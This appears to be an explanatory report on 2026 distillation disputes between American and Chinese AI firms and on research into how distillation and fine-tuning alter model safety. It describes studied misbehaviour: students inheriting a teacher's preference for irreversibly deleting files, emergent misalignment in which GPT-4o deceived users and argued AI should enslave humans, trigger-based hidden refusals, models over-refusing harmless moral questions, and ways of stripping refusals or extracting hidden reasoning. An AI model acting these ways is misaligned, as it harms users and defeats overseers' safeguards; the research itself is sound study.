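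Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

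These grounds are plausible, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions because it did not publish the underlying records. It is also difficult to tell who made each request, because the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Lichtenberg's article, published the next day, includes no response from any of the three companies. Other American companies made similar accusations that month. OpenAI had warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

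Anthropic had a policy position to defend as well as a product, since it supports American limits on chip sales to China. Strong Chinese models make it harder to argue that those limits work. In its post, Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that the limits are still needed because taking those abilities at scale requires advanced chips. It adds that copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. The count of exchanges doesn't depend on these arguments, but it doesn't establish the claim about Chinese progress either.

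### Larger counts

AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June, in a letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities in the largest such campaign it knew of. The letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of copying Claude by asking it millions of questions*, Alibaba had not responded publicly and nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

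By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column shows daily averages. The average for "between May and July" assumes all three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
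| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures don't measure the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. An agent can also send dozens of requests while working on a single programming task.

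The amount of training data is a poor guide to how much a model will improve. In the s1 experiments, training on 1,000 well-chosen solutions greatly improved performance in competition mathematics, and adding 58,000 more brought no substantial further gain.

If the relaying happened, people who tried Kimi through Moonshot's service may have mistaken Claude's answers for Kimi's and judged Kimi by them. People who ran the downloaded weights on their own machines would not have had this problem.

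Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen, the model family with the most derivatives on Hugging Face. A hobbyist who fine-tunes any of these versions whose weights Alibaba has published may unknowingly be starting from a partial imitation of Claude.

### Hiding the reasoning

Yudkowsky expected companies to protect themselves by hiding what their models produce, and Anthropic has partly done so. It now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful as training data than the original. It also uses a measure called "preserved thinking" to stop customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. This measure first applied only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. It now covers every account that uses the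 newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's API.

According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October that its defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning that others could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that the defences also reduce sales, disrupt some legitimate customers and require a good deal of engineering work. Anthropic urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, since imitators can otherwise move to whichever model is easiest to copy. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu had already switched from one well-protected Claude model to an older one and to another American company's model.

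### Chinese papers and patents

Reuters approached the question from the other side. For the November 2026 report in AsiaOne, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Some describe exactly what the researchers collected and which model they trained:

- In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen.
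- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026 researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters. A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously, said the practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

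These papers are in one way better evidence than Anthropic's, because the researchers were describing their own work, before the dispute became so heated, and had no reason to invent it. Anyone can also read the papers. But they describe small, open projects, similar to published Western ones such as Alpaca and s1. A paper with 10,750 examples is not evidence of a secret campaign with millions, and a company running such a campaign would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

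An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that researchers linked to the Chinese military were training specialised models on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The review drew partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It provides stronger evidence of who uses the method than of how well the resulting systems work.

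### Governments join the dispute

The White House took up the companies' complaint in an April 2026 memo, blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale campaigns. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". An American official told Reuters that in July American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property. By this account, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. Also in July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

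On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It said the companies' distillation campaigns had run since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The campaigns targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory gives Anthropic's charges official backing, but it isn't clearly independent of them, because Anthropic had been passing technical evidence to the authorities since at least February.

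The agencies also inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop. The government documents that Reuters read encourage distillation, but they contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

The American response since September has mostly concerned chips and government purchasing. Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. A bill introduced in the House on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would impose the same ban on the Department of Defense and extend it to models derived from the banned ones by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. Neither bill was law when Zhou wrote. A Commerce Department rule that took effect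 on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centres.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the September advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

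Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's view supports tighter controls and the people close to the developers have reputations to protect. DeepSeek's account of R1 supports the second view, because the first version improved at mathematics without a teacher's solutions. But that account is also a company's description of its own work, and it concerns mathematics more than the agent skills targeted in the 2026 campaigns.

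If Chinese AI progress depends heavily on distillation, it should slow when American companies block the practice. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, suggested in April that abilities gained this way might not last as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The first sign of a slowdown came on 26 November, in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month but had not done so, and one person familiar with the matter said better defences against distillation were part of the reason.

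The report of a delay of weeks comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai did not comment. The same person said the new limits on computing power could push the release into 2027, so the two causes of delay will be hard to separate from now on. Three days before the report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing 750-billion-parameter model and a new design. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times larger. If so, engineering can make up for some of what Z.ai has lost.

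### What a provider can see

A company that sells access to a model can see the accounts, payments, requests and timing. From these it can establish that thousands of accounts were linked and used to request the same kinds of material, and sometimes who controlled them. It usually can't see how the answers were used. SenseTime was an exception because it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which meant this work passed through Anthropic's systems.

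The counts can also be too low. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records. These conversations look like ordinary use in a provider's logs because the people who typed the requests were ordinary users.

Even a complete record of the requests would not be enough to measure how much the harvested answers helped the accused companies' models. That would require training the same model with and without the answers, as Boizard and colleagues did with a teacher model's reasoning, and only the accused companies have the data to do it.

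## Experiments on safety behaviour when models are imitated or fine-tuned

Gudibande and colleagues ran the earliest controlled test of whether models that imitate a chat assistant also pick up its safety behaviour. Their student models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. They gave the students prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead language models into abusive language. An automatic scorer rated the students' replies as significantly less toxic than those of the untuned LLaMA, and toxicity fell as the students trained on more ChatGPT answers. The team concluded that someone with a good base model can copy a company's caution as well as its style, without paying people to write safety examples. By contrast, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models copied from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

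LLaMA was a base model, though, so it had no refusal training to lose. Many developers now start from a model already trained as a chat assistant, and further fine-tuning can damage its safety behaviour.

### Copying a cautious teacher

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same families. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: training on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They measured safety as the share of adversarial harmful requests that failed to get a harmful answer. The distilled models scored 20%, compared with 80% for the matching assistants.

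Not all of this gap need be forgetting, since DeepSeek, for example, built most of its R1 students from base models.

The models trained on written-out reasoning show how uneven the changes can be.

| Measure | Ordinary assistants | After training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% |
| Toxicity score, instructions to avoid toxic language | 13.5% | 40.9% |
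| Biased answers, prompts that push for bias against a named group | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Biased answers, prompts that push for bias in general | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% |

These models refused more often but also wrote far more toxic text, even when instructed not to, so neither "safer" nor "less safe" describes them well. They refused most of the moral questions, even though these were only about whether an action was wrong.

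Another experiment trained models on a teacher model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages and fine-tuned three small assistants on them with LoRA. They then tested each model on 3,150 other requests and measured its compliance rate, the share of unsafe requests it carried out.

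| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Llama's rise could be due to chance, but the other two rises recurred when the team repeated the training. Student models had become less safe after being fine-tuned on thousands of replies from a safer model.

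o1-mini's replies may be part of the reason. An AI judge classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful accounts of controversial history or careful handling of an unsafe role-play. A small student may learn from the borderline replies to engage with a dangerous subject without learning where the teacher would stop. Removing them reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. But all three students also lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on school mathematics, and this loss persisted after the removal. Mathematics has nothing to do with refusals, so some of the harm was probably general forgetting.

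### Traits that the training data does not show

A builder who distrusts a teacher's habits might read its answers and delete the bad ones. Work on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, suggests that this can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
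2. A program discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers.
3. A copy of the original model, without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. Researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and it mentions cats more often than before.

One proposed explanation is that a model's parameters link unrelated words, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. A student that started from the same parameters has the same links, which would explain why the effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a base model.

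Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that called the student ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The effect was weak when the LoRA rank was very low or very high, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and did not appear in Llama 3.1.

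The paper therefore calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. This is only limited reassurance, because many community builders use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more dangerous trait than a fondness for wolves. They trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting files and accounts, had it write plans for tasks that called for no deletion, and discarded every plan containing listed words such as "remove" and "erase". They trained the student on the remaining plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it.

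The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, so part of the increase was unrelated to deletion. That student had apparently learned to act immediately instead of investigating.

In a second test, the agents could investigate first, and their commands were then carried out. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. This comparison is the better evidence that the preference itself had passed to the student. But when the instructions forbade deletion, students nearly always complied.

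Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the preference. An AI auditor checked 1,200 filtered plans and removed one, which did not reduce the effect. The filter itself may have leaked information. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the remaining tasks were not a random selection, and a reader checking each plan separately would not notice this.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakness reaches its student. They weakened two teachers' refusals to different degrees and trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless requests. With $t$ for a teacher's compliance rate and $s$ for a student's, the transfer ratio is

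$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{weakened}} - s_{\text{control}}}{t_{\text{weakened}} - t_{\text{original}}}$$

The control student trains on answers from the unaltered teacher. A ratio of 0 means none of the weakness passed on, and 1 means all of it did.

| Teacher's condition | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student | Llama 2 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Slightly weakened | 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
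| Weakened | 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| Strongly weakened | 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| Most weakened | 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4) \approx 0.61$. Qwen students got steadily worse as their teachers did, while Llama students barely changed until the teacher complied with almost everything. Each rate is based on 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences suggest that training a student on entirely harmless data written by an uncensored model from the same family could still weaken its refusals.

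Some hidden behaviours barely transfer when a student model trains only on text written by a teacher model. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing certain trigger words, which they did at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary requests from Dolly refused about 1% of triggered requests, about the same as untrained models. Other students learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next token. They refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5%, though none had seen the trigger in use.

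Students did pick up knowledge of a test from their teachers' written answers. When the teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a science test, their students' average score on it rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such knowledge slightly changes what a teacher writes on many subjects, while a trigger has no effect on texts that don't contain it. Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that students did not pick up a deletion habit that their teacher showed only after a trigger phrase, although that teacher's habit was also weaker.

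Hidden behaviours may spread more easily among open-weights models than from a closed service to its imitators. Anyone who downloads an open-weights teacher model can get its full output probabilities, which a company that sells only its model's text doesn't reveal.

### What ordinary fine-tuning wears away

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a faulty teacher model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two finished assistants on the Alpaca or Dolly data, then used GPT-4 to judge the assistants' replies to harmful requests.

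| Compliance rate before → after | Alpaca data | Dolly data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The same model's starting rate of harmful responses differs between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt. One pass through the data was enough to weaken refusals, most of all for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. For Llama, the team used the officially recommended settings. Adding several hundred safety examples to the Alpaca data limited GPT-3.5's rate to about 20%, still well above its starting rate.

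These models are now obsolete, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four later studies that also found a loss of safety after training on harmless instruction data. The choice of harmless examples also matters. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier work found that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones in a model's internal representations, and that training on these weakens safety.

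The amount by which fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour varies widely. König and colleagues trained control students on harmless answers written by unaltered copies of the same models, and the students' compliance rates rose by only one or two points. Training a model on answers in its own words probably weakens its safety behaviour less than training it on Alpaca's answers, though the two experiments used different tests and amounts of data.

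Deliberate removal of refusals is far more thorough than this accidental wear, and it takes little data or computing.

### The opening words of a refusal

One influential explanation for why training on recipes and summaries affects refusals is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) offers several pieces of evidence for this.

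Refusals begin in very similar ways. Given 330 harmful requests, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Those openings are also enough to make a base model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins with a refusal usually continues that way. Training could therefore produce most of an assistant's refusals by teaching it only to begin its answers with such words.

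To see whether developers' training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues compared assistants with their base models token by token. They used harmful answers that another model had already written. At each position $k$ in such an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

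The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next, and it is 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the base model gives the token "I" a probability of 10% and the assistant gives it 95%. If all other tokens count as one alternative, $D_k$ is about 2.0. If the probabilities are instead 50% and 52%, $D_k$ is below 0.001.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the assistant's predictions were close to those of a model with no refusal training.

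Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write refusals for training data refuse from the first word, and they rarely write an answer that starts to help and then stops. During RLHF, an assistant that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

Safety behaviour that depends on a response's first few words is easy to disturb. Instruction datasets such as Alpaca's consist mostly of answers that start helping at once, and a model fine-tuned on them may learn to respond to harmful requests in the same way. This explanation is an inference, because although Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most, they had trained the model on harmful examples rather than harmless ones such as recipes.

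Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also find that safety training changes early tokens most and later ones very little. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists other proposed explanations for the weakness of safety training. One is that refusals depend on a small share of a model's parameters. Another is that fine-tuned models slip back towards what they learned in pretraining because pretraining involved so much more data. These explanations are all compatible.

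Later work also suggests that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals more than its recognition of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, even as the model refuses less. If so, the model still has the information it needs to refuse, which should make refusals easier to restore.

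### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, and it can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. Although the training data concerned only programming, the model also deceived users, gave them malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

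The team published an extended account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues), in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

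*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments that narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The requested code was as faulty as the code that did have the effect, but the assistant did not appear to be harming the user by writing it. A plausible reading is that the model learned to act like an assistant that means harm, and then did so outside programming.

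Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. An uncensored model should answer harmless requests normally, and it causes harm only when a user asks for something harmful, whereas a misaligned model can give dangerous advice to a user who doesn't want any. Compliance rates measure only responses to harmful requests, so they could miss emergent misalignment entirely.

Open-weights models show the effect too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other triggers, including bad medical advice, advice on extreme sports, and reinforcement learning in which a model found ways to cheat.

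The change is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models give much worse answers to some questions than to others. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which questions those will be.

Researchers have a partial explanation. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work in which models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in nearly the same direction. The researchers who did that work argue that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad at only one thing.

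Further training on harmless data may hide the problem instead of fixing it. In another study that *Knowingly Wrong* summarises, models passed general tests after such training but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad data. A builder who starts from someone else's derivative therefore cannot be sure that the model is sound just because it answers ordinary questions normally.

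### Small models and single runs

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. With a suitable control, experiments on small models can show that a type of training can cause a particular kind of damage, but not how often that damage occurs in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which have also had more elaborate safety training.

Model size has no consistent effect in the results so far. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters picked up deletion habits, showing them in 33.1% and 22.8% of trials, compared with 3.8% and 6.6% for the untrained models. When Zhang and colleagues tried larger students in the o1-mini experiment, the compliance rate rose by 6.8 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, less than half the rise for the small Gemma 2, but by 8.4 points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Among the models Betley et al. tested, emergent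 misalignment was strongest in two of the more capable ones, GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

Chance differences between training runs can also affect results more than the factor under study. Three students of the deletion-prone agents, trained in the same way, chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. When Dang and colleagues removed the one plan the auditor had found suspicious and trained again, the second student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, even though the data was cleaner.

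Nearly all the safety scores come from AI judges. In a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o's verdicts differed from human verdicts by 4.6%, more than the 2.6-point rise that Zhang and colleagues report for the smaller Qwen3. The same judge scored the model before and after training, so the rise may still be real. But these judges score whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it is accurate, and a small model's unsafe reply can be too inaccurate to be useful.

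## Why people make uncensored models, and why others object

In most of those experiments, refusals weakened by accident, but the makers of uncensored models remove them on purpose. Some have explained why in blog posts and interviews. Their critics have also replied mostly in interviews, so the evidence on both sides is largely testimony and argument.

### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

The first uncensored variants appeared in spring 2023, soon after the first imitation models. OpenAI's models had written the training answers for Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, and some of those answers were refusals. A model trained on them learned when to refuse and how to word a refusal, whether or not its builders had planned this. In *Uncensored Models*, the programmer Eric Hartford compared this process to a big brother teaching a little brother.

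He gave an example from WizardLM's training data. A user sets a word puzzle in which a spy must hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. The answer is a refusal to help with espionage. WizardLM's builders had filtered out short answers containing "sorry", but this refusal does not contain the word.

Hartford removed every refusal and slanted answer he could find in the data, as someone else had already done for Vicuna. He then repeated WizardLM's original training and released the result in May 2023 as WizardLM-Uncensored. According to *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), Hartford was frustrated that ChatGPT refused some questions on ethical grounds, and he began the project after Microsoft laid him off.

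The new model was not completely uncensored, perhaps because Hartford missed some refusals in the data. When The New York Times tested it, it refused to explain how to build a bomb, but it described ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar requests.

Slanted answers are harder to find than refusals. A reader commenting on Hartford's post asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether he was just replacing one bias with his own.

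### Whose values a model should have

Hartford thought OpenAI's alignment, meaning its training of models to follow chosen values, was "pretty good" for general purposes, and that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. But he objected to one company's choices spreading to models that other people built and ran. In his view, ChatGPT reflected American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He argued that every group, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, should have a model that suits it.

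Others have since made similar arguments. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that removes refusals, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate" (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 31 May 2026). The free-speech researcher Jordi Calvet-Bademunt says in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that heavy restrictions on chatbots reduce the range of views people can find, because people increasingly use them to get information.

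A study by Meta's Oversight Board gives this concern some support. Researchers asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticising political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive leader or government, according to the Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*. Criticising a head of state is ordinary political speech in many countries, so users there have good reason to find such refusals needless.

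Politicians can also pressure a company. Mchangama describes in *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* how Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma had made up defamatory stories about her and told Google to shut it down. Google disabled consumer access the next day. Gemma's weights were public, so people who had already downloaded them could keep using the model.

The obvious objection to Hartford's post is that extremists are an interest group too. Hartford published this objection himself in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, where he had GPT-4 argue against his post and then defend it. The defence was that the police should deal with extremist groups, and that restricting the tool might suppress legitimate speech. Hartford found merit on both sides but called his own argument "of course, correct". The exchange lists arguments but is not evidence of what any critic believed.

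Uncensoring a model also does not give it a particular group's outlook. WizardLM-Uncensored still learned from tens of thousands of other ChatGPT answers, with whatever assumptions they contained. A Muslim or Republican model would need further training on examples chosen for that purpose.

### Removing state censorship

Removing refusals is easiest to justify when they stem from a government's political demands. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses "global" censorship to mean requests that all the leading models decline, such as requests for help with a violent attack. "Local" censorship covers requests that one developer's model declines or answers misleadingly because of that developer's own policies or politics.

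The team collected about 10,000 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 would not answer properly, although none of three American models had flagged them as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. It answered the other 97.3% with a stock statement favourable to China, without its usual reasoning. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of these cases. The behaviour is in R1's weights, so it continues when people run the model on their own machines.

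Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the weights in 2025 as R1 1776, a name that eWeek says stands for freedom of information. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. It reports that the model reasons as well as the original. Perplexity itself calls the model's answers "unbiased".

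Perplexity had a narrower aim than Hartford. It wanted to remove only one government's censorship, rather than every refusal. Most objections to uncensored models hardly apply here, because a frank answer about Taiwan's history, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

The two kinds of censorship can be hard to separate in practice. Naseh and colleagues first tried an existing set of 1,156 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Even OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of them, and the team found that many of the questions were harmful requests that happened to mention China. Training a model to answer all of them would remove ordinary safeguards along with the political censorship.

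### Fiction, research and security work

Hartford's second reason was that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who commit rape, torture and murder, and he pointed out that *Game of Thrones* is full of such acts. He also defended erotic role-play between adults and curiosity. He wrote that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one, and that the knowledge is not illegal. That last claim is too simple, since Britain, for example, makes it an offence to possess some information useful to terrorists without a reasonable excuse.

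Andreas Köpf, who led the volunteer team behind OpenAssistant, told Thompson that an early version of their safety system was too cautious and blocked answers to legitimate questions. The volunteers then split between those who wanted better safeguards and those who wanted none. One wrote that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if asked, because it should have no arbitrary limits.

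A more practical reason is security work. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and study cyberattacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, an American counter-terrorism research centre, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Safety researchers also need such models. König and colleagues had to weaken their teacher models' refusals before they could measure how much of that weakness passed to the student models.

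Businesses have begun to sell uncensored models. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a start-up offers a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 without its refusals, for offensive security work and testing AI agents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous abilities without oversight.

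These uses show that some people need a model that refuses less, but not that everyone should be able to download one. A company can check who a security researcher is before giving them a less restricted service, but the publisher of a model file cannot. Hartford's novelist has a better claim to a public download, because few novelists could pass a check designed for security firms. But a developer could also help the novelist by training the model to refuse fewer requests for fiction while keeping its other refusals.

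### Knives, lighters and ownership

Hartford wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car, lighter and knife did what he wanted, and he did not see why a program on his own machine should argue with him. He ended his post by telling readers that they were responsible for what they did with a model's output, as they would be with a knife or a car. Weidmann makes a similar argument, comparing a model to a search engine. He sees criminal use as a consequence of models being tools.

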